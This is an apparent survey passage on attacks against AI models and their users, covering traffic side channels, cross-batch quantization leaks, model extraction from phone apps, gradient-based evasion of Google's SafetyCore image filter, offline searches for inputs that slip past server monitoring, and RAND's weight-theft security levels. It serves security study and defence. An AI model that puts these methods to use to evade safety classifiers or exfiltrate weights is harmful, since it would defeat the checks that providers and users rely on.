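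That projection is fragile. For four of the models, the projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, which is what one false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would produce. A test of that size with no false alarms doesn't rule out a rate of one in 2,340. At that rate, an eavesdropper who watched a million conversations and caught 20 of the 100 about money laundering would also flag about 430 innocent ones. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection, but they expect attackers with more data to do better than they did.

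They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Fake packets also typically double or triple the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or never replied.

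Padding doesn't hide the timing of packets. Carlini and Nasr used the delays between packets to tell medical questions from coding questions on open-source systems that used speed-up methods. After several exchanges, they were right between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method. On ChatGPT's website, they also used packet sizes, and distinguished the two topics about 80% of the time from a single message. They identified the user's language from ten possible languages about half the time.

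These timing patterns don't always last. An attack on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly became no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI changed how it ran the model. Carlini and Nasr's attacks on Claude stayed effective throughout the month. *Speedbumps* (2026) still lists speculative decoding as a source of leaks.

An eavesdropper can recover more by combining sizes, timings and knowledge of a particular application. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that only one of seven common ways of setting up a chatbot was fully defended. Their method collects conversations through the same application the victim uses. It then finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's and has language models write a question and answer that fit the victim's traffic.

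On medical and legal chatbots, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. But a reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so it could still get a drug or a name wrong. Medical and legal chatbots may also be easier targets than general ones, because an adversary can guess roughly what people will ask.

An adversary can also use traffic to identify which model is answering. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports identifying the model with 93.2% accuracy. Rewording the prompts lowered this to 69.5%. An adversary who has identified the model could choose an attack suited to it, but none of these traffic studies recovered any weights.

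### On the same machine

Providers usually process several customers' requests together in a batch, which uses the hardware more efficiently. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, April 2026) describes how one customer's text can slightly change another's results. The paper calls this effect Quantamination, after quantization, which means rounding numbers to save memory.

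With 8-bit quantization, the program divides the range of values into 255 equal steps:

step = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

Suppose the activations for an adversary's request run from 0 to 5.1, so each rounding step is 0.02. A value of 1.00 is exactly 50 steps, so it stays at 1.00. The program then adds another customer's request to the batch, with activations up to 15.3, and calculates one step size for both. The step becomes 0.06, and 1.00 rounds to 17 steps, or 1.02. Small differences like this change the probabilities in the adversary's answer.

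The adversary can then run the model with their own request and guesses at the other customer's next token, trying likely tokens first, until one reproduces the probability they saw. In tests on two general-purpose models with 70 million and 135 million weights, this took about 1,340 and 990 guesses per token, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing. The method identified at least 99.6% of the tokens, excluding attempts that took more than four hours.

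The attack exposes users' text, not the model's weights. The adversary has to get into the same batch as the victim, see precise log-probabilities, and either have a copy of the model or control whole batches on the service. The tests used batches of only two requests. Foerster and colleagues also found that log-probabilities on a real service varied when they sent the same prompt repeatedly, and this variation could hide the effect.

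The adversary must also be able to guess the secret. When Foerster and colleagues tried the method on pictures of handwritten digits, it nearly always found the victim's picture if it was among the candidates. If it wasn't, the method identified the digit only 10% to 16% of the time, barely better than guessing.

At least four widely used software frameworks (vLLM, SGLang, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch) calculate a single step size for the whole batch, either by default or as an option. Calculating a separate step size for each token removes the leak. Many systems already do this because it is more accurate, and it can also be faster.

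*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the adversary's program runs on the same processor core as the model. The attack uses AMX, the matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. The processor cuts power to this unit when it is idle, and waking it takes up to 20,000 clock cycles. If the adversary's multiplication runs quickly, another program must have used the unit recently.

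An adversary can sometimes use a model's response time to test whether an example was in its training data. Some models skip their later layers once they are confident, which makes them respond faster, and models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. Kalyanapu and colleagues tried this test on a transformer of this type and were right 81% of the time. They correctly identified 78% of training examples but also flagged 16% of the others. At those rates, an adversary who tested 1,000 records, of which 10 were in the training data, would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 158.

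Another test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its parts, called experts. When the experts required different amounts of work, the delays revealed which one the token went to, with 100% accuracy. An adversary would learn that step in the computation, but not what the expert calculated or what its weights were.

GateBleed worked even when the multiplications ran inside Intel SGX, which encrypts a program's memory and keeps the rest of the machine from reading it. Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that blocks the most serious versions of the attack. A more complete fix would turn off the multiplication unit whenever the processor switches between programs, which the researchers estimate would use 2% to 12% more power. GPUs might have similar delays, but the experiments covered only Intel processors.

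Kalyanapu and colleagues mention an older attack, Cache Telepathy, that recovered models' architectures by monitoring which parts of the processor's cache the models used. A company can protect itself from such attacks by keeping other people's programs off its machines.

### Beside the hardware

A chip's power draw and radio emissions can depend on the numbers it is multiplying. Suppose a chip draws more power when the result has more 1s in binary, and an adversary wants to know whether a weight is 5 or 6. They send in 3 and then 5. If the weight is 5, the results are 15 and 25, which have four and three 1s, so the power should fall slightly. If the weight is 6, the results are 18 and 30, which have two and four 1s, so the power should rise. Repeating the measurement would average out the noise.

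Kalyanapu and colleagues cite attacks that measured power use to recover information about a model or to help copy it. Batina and colleagues recovered networks from electromagnetic emissions, but those networks were simple, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a large language model. Intel's AMX unit can do 1,024 multiplications in one clock cycle, so one measurement would mix the effects of many weights. The number of layers may be easier to recover, because an attacker would look at the overall pattern of activity instead of individual multiplications.

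An attacker who can place a measuring instrument beside an open server might do better to attack its memory than to measure side channels, even if the memory is encrypted. A phone's owner can measure it for as long as they like, but may not need to if they can read the model's weights directly.

An adversary can sometimes measure power without being in the room. An attack called Platypus extracted secrets from SGX-protected programs by using the power readings that Intel processors provide to software. Another, Hertzbleed, relied on processors slowing down when they draw too much power, which turns a difference in power into a difference in time. These attacks recovered data from the processor but weren't aimed at model weights. Operators can make them harder by restricting access to the readings or fixing the processor's speed.

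### How much distance helps

In the blog post *Side-channels*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that physical distance is the best defense against an attacker trying to get information out of a computer. The attacker can use accurate clocks, microphones and magnetic sensors, and nearly everything that happens inside the machine emits signals that are hard to neutralize. He adds that even distance is far from perfect, because timing information travels as far as the outputs do.

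Keeping people away from a server makes its power use and radio noise much harder to measure, but researchers timed cached prompts and GPT-4's answers over the internet. Language models can take a large fraction of a second to produce a token, so differences in their speed are much easier to detect from far away than the tiny delays in most timing attacks. An eavesdropper can also observe traffic on a user's Wi-Fi network, which may be a thousand miles from the data center.

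Most of davidad's post is about the opposite problem, whether a program inside a computer can learn about the world outside, and his commenters mainly challenged that part. One of their objections was that an output can reveal something about the hardware, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A program that splits a long sum among eight processor cores may therefore get a slightly different answer from one that uses a single core.

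Foerster and colleagues cite work that used numerical differences like these to identify the hardware and software running a model. This information is in the output itself, so it reaches anyone who receives the output in enough detail, however far away they are. Quantamination also works from any distance, although the adversary's request has to be in the same batch as the victim's.

Another commenter objected that modern processors leak a lot and probably have many undiscovered flaws. davidad agreed about leaks from the computer to the outside. GateBleed, a later example, shows why keeping adversaries at a distance also requires not sharing a processor with strangers.

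Distance does not hide the timing and size of replies, but a provider could hide them by sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection, but it would use more bandwidth, and customers would lose much of the speed that methods like speculative decoding provide.

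## Studies of models on devices the adversary holds

Many phone apps come with a trained model, so anyone who installs the app also gets the model's weights. Developers put models on phones because they respond quickly there, work offline, and keep users' photos and messages off the company's servers. The model file is often unencrypted.

### How many models apps leave readable

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two large Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. To check whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy:

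H = −Σ p_b log₂ p_b

A byte can take 256 values, and p_b is the share of the file's bytes with value b. Encrypted data looks random, with every value about equally common, so H is close to its maximum of 8. Unencrypted model files typically had an H between 3.5 and 7.5, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) had unprotected models. The share was 74% on Google Play and 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, so the 602 may include apps whose developers tried to disguise the models without encrypting them.

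Encryption protects a model in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, and the phone's owner can inspect the app's memory while it runs. Sun and colleagues tried this on 82 apps with standard tools. They could get the model to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered the decrypted model from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper gives 66%). They recovered a model even from a loan app that had encrypted each model individually and then the archive containing them.

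Many app developers buy their models from the same suppliers, so these 18 models affected 347 apps. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept their method simple, and a more skilled adversary might have recovered some of the other 11.

Later studies were larger. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, cites one that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that writes scripts to run an app's model through the app's own code. An adversary can then use the model without working out how the developer stored or encrypted the weights. DeMistify worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

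Phone makers also ship models on their devices. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems, including copies of the same model for different devices, and could read the learned parameters in 368. Some of the 368 are less certain because the test looked for plausible numbers in only a sample of each file. Of the 281 weight files in that count, 43 passed with samples that contained only one repeated value.

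More than half of the 1,137 files came from system software that anyone can download, so an adversary could get those files without an iPhone.

Most of the models in these surveys are small and do one job, such as recognizing a face, sorting text messages or predicting when a battery will finish charging. A company that put a valuable language model on a phone might protect it better.

### What a copied model shows about how it was made

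Model files often contain information about the software that produced them. All 166 Apple files in one newer format included an internal build code, and files like these also listed versions of the training tools. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple built its American text-message filter with PyTorch 2.1.2. A separate settings file showed that the filter needs a score of 0.85 to label a message promotional. They also recovered the layer-by-layer design of a model that detects Siri's wake word.

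An adversary can infer some of the training method from a model's structure. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) did this in *Breaking SafetyCore* with the model in SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that checks images for nudity. Google Messages uses the service to blur explicit pictures and show a warning. The researchers found the model in an unencrypted file on a Pixel 6 phone.

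The model takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives four scores, each converted separately to a number between 0 and 1. At least one score rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, while all four stayed below it for harmless ones. The researchers concluded that Google had probably trained the model to minimize binary cross-entropy, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

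Here y is the correct label, 1 or 0, and p is the model's score. When y = 1, the expression equals −log p, the same quantity that distillation sums over a teacher's tokens.

The researchers learned much less about the training data. They tried to reconstruct typical training images by searching for inputs that the model would score highly, but the search failed. They suspect it failed because the images in each category were too varied. A better method might succeed, but even with all the weights, this adversary inferred only a likely training objective and recovered no training images.

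### Gradients

The gradient is the main thing that possession gives an adversary beyond a working copy. It shows how much the model's output would change if each number in the input changed slightly:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Here x is the input, δᵢ is the change to its i-th number, and gᵢ is the corresponding number in the gradient.

A SafetyCore image consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colors. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, each gᵢ is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the adversary may change each number by at most 0.01. If the adversary changes every number by the full 0.01 in the direction that raises the raw score, the score rises by about 1.5. That could take a harmless picture from −1 (which converts to 0.27) to 0.5 (which converts to 0.62), and the app would blur it. If the adversary chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically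 move the raw score by only about 0.004.

An adversary who has the weights can calculate the whole gradient in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. With only an account, they could estimate it by changing one input number at a time, but this would take 150,529 queries, or about 42 hours at one query per second, and the service would have to return precise scores.

SafetyCore's weights were stored as 8-bit integers, which don't allow gradients to be calculated directly. Guyomard and colleagues therefore converted them back:

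w ≈ s(q − z)

Here q is the stored integer, and s and z are two settings saved in the same file. If s is 0.02 and z is 10, a stored 60 becomes a weight of 1.00. The original weight could have been anything from 0.99 to 1.01, which was close enough for the attack.

They used the gradient to make small changes to three harmless images, and Google Messages blurred all three. They argue that the same method would get explicit images past the filter, but they didn't show this for ethical reasons. They also don't say how many attempts they made, so the three successes don't give a success rate, and their claim that an adversary could fully bypass the filter with any image goes further than their evidence. The changes are also fragile, since saving an image as a JPEG would remove part of them.

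An adversary can sometimes attack a model using the gradient of a related one, because app developers often fine-tune public models. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses on phones, describes an attack that identified the public model behind an app and used a closely related model to work out how to fool the app's version. The attack succeeded on 38 of 53 Android apps.

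Gradients help less with text, because a word can't be changed by 1%. Simple edits may work without gradients. Agyemang and colleagues used none when they inserted invisible characters into 20 test messages, and Apple's filter for Indian English changed its label for 13. An adversary might use gradients to find less obvious edits.

### Unlimited trials that nobody records

An adversary with a copy of a model can also run it as often as they like. *Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank whose website runs a model on each customer's device to choose a special offer. The bank expects each customer to see one offer, but a customer can feed the model invented personal details to find out which offers other customers get.

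The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts and Adobe, tested this using data from a telecommunications retailer. They measured how long it took to find inputs that produced every possible offer from a small neural network:

| What the adversary could see | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs the model uses and a separate score for each offer | Gradients | 0.05 seconds |
| The inputs the model uses | Random queries | 1.5 seconds |
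| The inputs the model uses, mixed with 1,000 that it ignores | Random queries | 55 seconds |

The gradient-based method was about 1,000 times as fast as the slowest one. That speed would make little difference to someone who owns the phone and can wait a minute, but it would matter on a service that charged for each query or monitored for unusual ones. With a random forest, a different kind of model, 5,000 random queries revealed only about 80% of the offers.

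Atrey and colleagues suggest making a model's answers worse as the number of queries grows, until the model outputs only noise. This could deter a curious customer, but an adversary who had saved the original model file could restore it whenever the answers began to get worse.

### Returning the system to the same state

If a customer were a computer program, a salesman whose pitch failed could restore the customer from a saved copy and try again on someone who had never heard it. With a human customer, he has to find someone new.

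The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes this danger in *Secure homes for digital people*, a 2021 post about hypothetical simulations of human minds. An attacker could save a snapshot of the simulated person and expose it to "a billion different inputs" until one produced the response they wanted. This could work even on a person who was almost always careful, because the attacker needs only one lapse.

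Suppose one message in a million would get a model to reveal a secret. Someone who could send 700 messages, the average per account in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, would have about a 0.07% chance of finding one. Someone who could send a billion would find about 1,000. Chatbots already start each new conversation with no memory of the last, so restoring a snapshot helps an adversary most against systems that keep a memory or respond more cautiously after repeated attempts.

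The adversary can then use successful attacks against copies they don't control, so guarding the servers gives less protection once the same weights are available elsewhere. If the army in the bridge example runs the same model on its laptops and its servers, someone with a captured laptop could search for wording that makes the model call an unsafe bridge safe. They could then send that wording to the data center in a single query, which monitoring would probably miss.

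Attacks on KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any human, show what an adversary can achieve by practicing against a copy of a model. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat KataGo. This program could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its gradients or weights directly. Training it took a small fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although the attacking program played ordinary Go badly, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting KataGo to make serious blunders.

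Without further training, the attacking program only occasionally beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but a human expert learned the strategy and used it to beat several programs. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, including training KataGo against the known attacks. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers usually beat all three defended versions.

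### Changing the model

An adversary can also edit the weights or train the model further. On a virtual iPhone with its protections disabled, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in a model that determines whether to group a user's recent interactions or show the latest first. The edit flipped the model's output for seven of eight test inputs, and the team saw no check that would have detected it.

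Altering someone else's iPhone would be much harder, because Apple seals its system files and checks the seal when the phone starts. After a restart, the researchers' device reverted to the original model. But the seal doesn't stop an adversary from copying a model to another computer and changing it there.

AI models on phones usually come in a format that can be run but not trained. Huang and colleagues describe tools that rebuild trainable versions, including the one that Guyomard and colleagues used. A rival could adapt such a model to a new task for much less than it would cost to train one from scratch. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a face-recognition model might cost about $772,000, most of it a year's salary for five engineers. That figure depends heavily on the team size they assumed.

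### Keys and disguises on the phone

An encrypted model must be decrypted to run, so some developers try to make the decrypted version hard to use. MMGuard changes a model so that it works properly only with a key derived from a particular app. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 43 apps and lengthened startup by 50% to 69%, or about 450 milliseconds on average. But the code that generates the key is also on the phone, where an adversary can study or alter it.

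Other tools disguise the model's structure and weights. One of these, DynaMO, mixes a secret transformation into one step of the calculation and cancels it in another. For example, a program could store a weight of 2 as 10 and divide the result by 5 later, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

In the tests that Huang and colleagues cite, DynaMO reduced the share of weights an attack could extract, from 98.76% to 52.52%, while using 28.1% more memory. The disguised model still has to give the right answers, so an adversary who watches it run can look for the steps that undo the disguise. They can also run the whole app without removing the disguise, as DeMistify does.

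A tool called THEMIS watermarks models to help owners recognize stolen copies. It successfully marked the models in 327 of 403 apps. It reduced some models' accuracy by up to 12.76%, and a thief who changed a model's outputs could make the watermark harder to detect.

### Secure areas

Many phones have a secure area, such as Arm's TrustZone, that even the main operating system can't read. A provider could send an encrypted model to the phone and have it decrypted only inside this area. The phone's owner could then use the model but couldn't copy its weights from ordinary memory.

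Secure areas usually have little memory and limited access to the chips that make models run quickly. This is a serious limitation because 54% of the apps with on-device models in Sun and colleagues' survey used a graphics processor. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to run a language model in TrustZone with access to the phone's AI processor. Huang and colleagues report that the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than without protection, and later tokens took 1.3% to 4.9% longer. Those delays seem small enough for ordinary use, but phone makers don't yet offer a widely used system that makes this easy for developers.

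Some designs protect only part of the model. NNSplitter keeps 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware and changes the exposed copy so that its accuracy falls to 10%. Others leave disguised weights outside the secure hardware and use the hardware to correct the results.

An adversary may be able to undo the disguise by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model the developer started from. Suppose the public model contains the weight lists (3, 4) and (4, −3), and the developer's private version has (3.1, 4) and (4, −2.9). The developer multiplies each private list by its own secret number and shuffles the order of the lists, leaving (12, −8.7) and (15.5, 20) in ordinary memory. Because (15.5, 20) points in nearly the same direction as (3, 4), the adversary can pair them and estimate that the secret multiplier was about 5.

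The ArrowMatch attack uses this similarity of direction to recover the private weights of language models. The paper that introduced it also proposes a defense that randomizes the directions, which adds about 46% overhead.

Even a perfect secure area could hide a model's weights and gradients and still let the phone's owner ask the model unlimited questions. The owner could then search for a harmful input or collect answers to train an imitation. The owner can also take physical measurements, and one attack that Huang and colleagues cite inferred a model's architecture from the phone's power use.

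A provider could again count and limit requests by keeping one necessary step on its server. In the bank example, the phone might output only "offer 17" and have to look up its meaning on the server. Atrey and colleagues also suggest running an encrypted model on the phone and having the server decrypt each new result. With either method, the model would no longer work fully offline.

### Code that keeps secrets on hostile hardware

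Christiano's post proposes a way to keep a program's secrets from an adversary who has all its code and complete control of the computer. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with limited computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. This protection is much stronger than the obfuscation used on today's phones, but it depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

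Christiano wanted to protect a simulated person and the virtual home they live in. The same construction could protect other programs that run step by step:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Christiano treats a program as memory plus code that turns the current memory and input into new memory and an output. He puts the code inside an obfuscated controller with a secret key. The computer's owner stores the memory in encrypted form and gives it to the controller with each new input. The controller checks that it signed this memory, decrypts it, runs the code for one step, then encrypts and signs the new memory and returns it to the owner.

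The owner can't read the memory, and can't usefully change it because the controller would reject the altered version. If C were a language model, the owner shouldn't be able to extract its weights or calculate gradients from them. The owner could still stop the program, run many copies, or restore an earlier snapshot.

This is too slow to be practical for now. Christiano put the slowdown at something like a factor of 10 billion, at which a one-second answer would take 317 years. He suggested using obfuscation only for a small controller and doing most of the computation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. He guessed that this might be 100 to 1,000 times as slow as ordinary computing. With further improvements, he wouldn't have been surprised by an overall slowdown of a factor of 2, but he also thought 10 or 10,000 quite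 plausible. At a factor of 10,000, the one-second answer would take nearly three hours.

Obfuscation alone can't prevent replay, because the owner can restore an old snapshot and its signature will still be valid. Christiano's simplest solution adds a small tamper-resistant device with a counter. The device signs each input together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The controller accepts an input only if its count matches the program's current step, so the owner can't try a different input at an earlier step. A trusted outside party could do the same job, but the program would have to contact that party for every new input.

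He also describes a version that needs only simple devices, each of which holds two secrets and can reveal just one. For every step, the controller converts the input into 100 binary digits, and each digit determines which secret one of 100 devices must reveal. A different input would almost certainly produce different digits, so replaying the step with a different input would require some device to reveal its second secret. These solutions make the program depend on trusted hardware again, though the hardware does much less than a secure area that runs the whole model.

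The protected program could also leak its secrets. Christiano notes that an adversary could send trillions of inputs to look for a software flaw, or persuade the simulated person to reveal their own code.

An adversary may not need the program's code, because they can train an imitation on its inputs and outputs and run that as often as they like. But the imitation may not share the program's rare weaknesses, so an input that manipulates the imitation could fail on the program. Similarly, the strategy that beat KataGo usually failed against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

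## Security assessments and hardware tests: what a secure data center prevents

An adversary who holds a phone or laptop can copy its model, restart it and query it for as long as they like. Running the model on a server, even in an ordinary data center, removes most of these advantages. A high-security data center adds protection mainly against thieves and dishonest staff.

| | Device the adversary holds | Ordinary cloud service | High-security data center |
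|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The adversary can copy them unless secure hardware hides them | A thief has to break in or find an insider | A thief has to get past several independent barriers |
| Internal states | Readable at every layer | Hidden from customers but not from some staff | Hidden from customers and nearly all staff |
| Number of trials | Unlimited | Price, account rules and monitoring set a limit | Much the same for customers |
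| Ability to reset | The adversary can restore any saved state | Customers can start a new conversation or open a new account | Much the same for customers |
| Records of use | The adversary can delete them | The provider keeps them | The provider keeps them in hardware that resists tampering |
| Ability to patch | The adversary can keep the old version | The provider can update every copy | The provider can update every copy, after slower checks |
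| Physical signals | The adversary can measure them at leisure | Customers can measure only timing and traffic | Shielding, device bans and fixed response times hide more |

A customer can't access a model's activations or gradients through an ordinary account, but an engineer who can log in to the server might. A high-security data center can encrypt the server's memory so that the engineer sees nothing useful.

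Every trial on a server passes through the provider's systems, which can refuse it, delay it or charge for it. Starting a new conversation doesn't restore a customer's used-up allowance or remove a warning from the account. After an attack, the provider can also search its records for other accounts that tried the same wording. In the bridge example, however, the army might never find out that someone had used a captured laptop to discover a weakness.

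Even if the army found out, it could fix only the laptops it still had. The adversary could keep studying the old model on the captured laptop. A cloud provider can replace the model for everyone, though customers may complain.

Shielding and device bans matter only against an adversary who can get near the server. The two kinds of data center differ very little for someone with an ordinary account, who can collect a model's answers for distillation from either.

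### Who might steal the weights

The most detailed public assessment of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024). It concentrates on weights because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy of such a model would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per 1,000 tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

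The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used on other targets. The experts then scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was a technology company with ordinary security.

Some of the 38 routes are familiar, such as guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, placing a spy among job candidates, tampering with equipment before delivery, and seizing the building with soldiers. Model extraction and distillation are also on the list. Eight were probably feasible only for states.

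RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded buildings, and weights only on servers |
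| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Encrypted computation and hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

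An insider has much less money than a criminal group but may already have access to the weights. RAND puts the two in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment.

State attackers have advantages that money alone can't quickly buy. They keep stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. They can intercept communications and give their agents legal cover. They can also use the same tools in many operations, so attacking one more company may cost far less than developing the attack did. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year.

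Several national security experts told the researchers that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND therefore warns that its scores may be too low. The scores are expert judgments, and this secrecy makes them hard for outsiders to check. The experts agreed fairly well on the scores for amateurs and criminals but much less on those for states.

### Slowing a thief down

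Model weights are so large that limiting how fast data can leave the servers makes them slow to steal. A trillion 8-bit weights take up a terabyte. Suppose hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, which is enough for about 250,000 tokens of text per second. A thief would need 11.6 days to copy the weights using the whole connection, and customers would notice that the service had stopped. If the thief used only 1% of the connection to stay hidden, copying the weights would take more than three years.

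The thief could shorten this by compressing the weights, perhaps to 4 bits each, with some loss of quality. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect customers, while others thought they wouldn't work and would seriously harm legitimate use.

The higher levels also rely on independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers may share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch several of them off, which raises the attacker's chance.

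RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. It didn't think standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operations. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the upper levels are best read as sensible precautions whose effect nobody has measured.

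### Where AI companies stand

AI companies don't publish which security level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to make SL5 possible. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said researchers' laptops still sometimes held model weights, which RAND's SL2 rules out.

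This estimate came from one well-placed person and is now more than a year old. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says only that most leading developers might already be using the measures at the lower levels. Neither source is an audit, so actual security could be better or worse.

Work on SL5, the highest security level, has become more concrete with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a standard for AI data centers that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. But Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could serve customers at all at SL5. If it couldn't, it would lose most of its reason for running the model.

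### Running a model inside encrypted hardware

Ordinary servers and phones have to decrypt a model's weights to use them, so anyone who controls the operating system can read the weights from memory. Confidential inference prevents this with a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware such as SGX or the secure area on a phone. Anthropic describes confidential inference as a way to process encrypted data and show that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it.

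The design principles and security risks are the subject of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). In a typical arrangement, the process goes like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate system. The server receives only the encrypted file.
2. The server's processor starts a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own encrypted memory. The server's main operating system doesn't have the key to that memory.
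3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code in the virtual machine and signs a report containing it. This is called attestation.
4. The owner's key system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected machine can read.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights. It then decrypts the user's question, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

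If a dishonest administrator adds one line to the approved program so that it copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the key system does not release the key. But if the approved program contains a flaw that lets someone copy the weights, the fingerprint still matches and the key system releases the key. Attestation shows which code is running, but someone still has to make sure that the code is safe.

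Large models also need graphics processors, or GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines Intel's protected virtual machines (TDX) with a similar mode on Nvidia GPUs. The links between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs, carry only encrypted data. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation checks succeed. These measures protect the weights, activations, questions and answers throughout the computation.

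The owner's staff then need much less access to sensitive data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that stealing the weights from such a system would require breaking the same protections that keep users' questions private. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production.

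Customers still receive ordinary answers, so confidential inference doesn't stop distillation.

### Reading encrypted memory with cheap equipment

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment | Memory type | How it works |
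|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Under €50 | DDR4 | Redirects the processor to memory that the attacker controls |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Up to about $1,000 | DDR4 | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Records encrypted data, as WireTap does |

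Keysight (2025), an electronics company, reports that the interposers used in the first two attacks cost $50 to $1,000 and that both attacks defeated attestation as well as secrecy.

Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then starts redirecting protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). This lets the attacker alter encrypted memory or replace it with an older copy. Battering RAM followed BadRAM, an attack the same Leuven team published in 2024. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM in software, but KU Leuven says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

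TEE.fail relies on a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an eavesdropper sees the encrypted text change from 8F to 3A and back to 8F. They know the original answer has returned, and if they learn what 8F means, they also know what 3A means.

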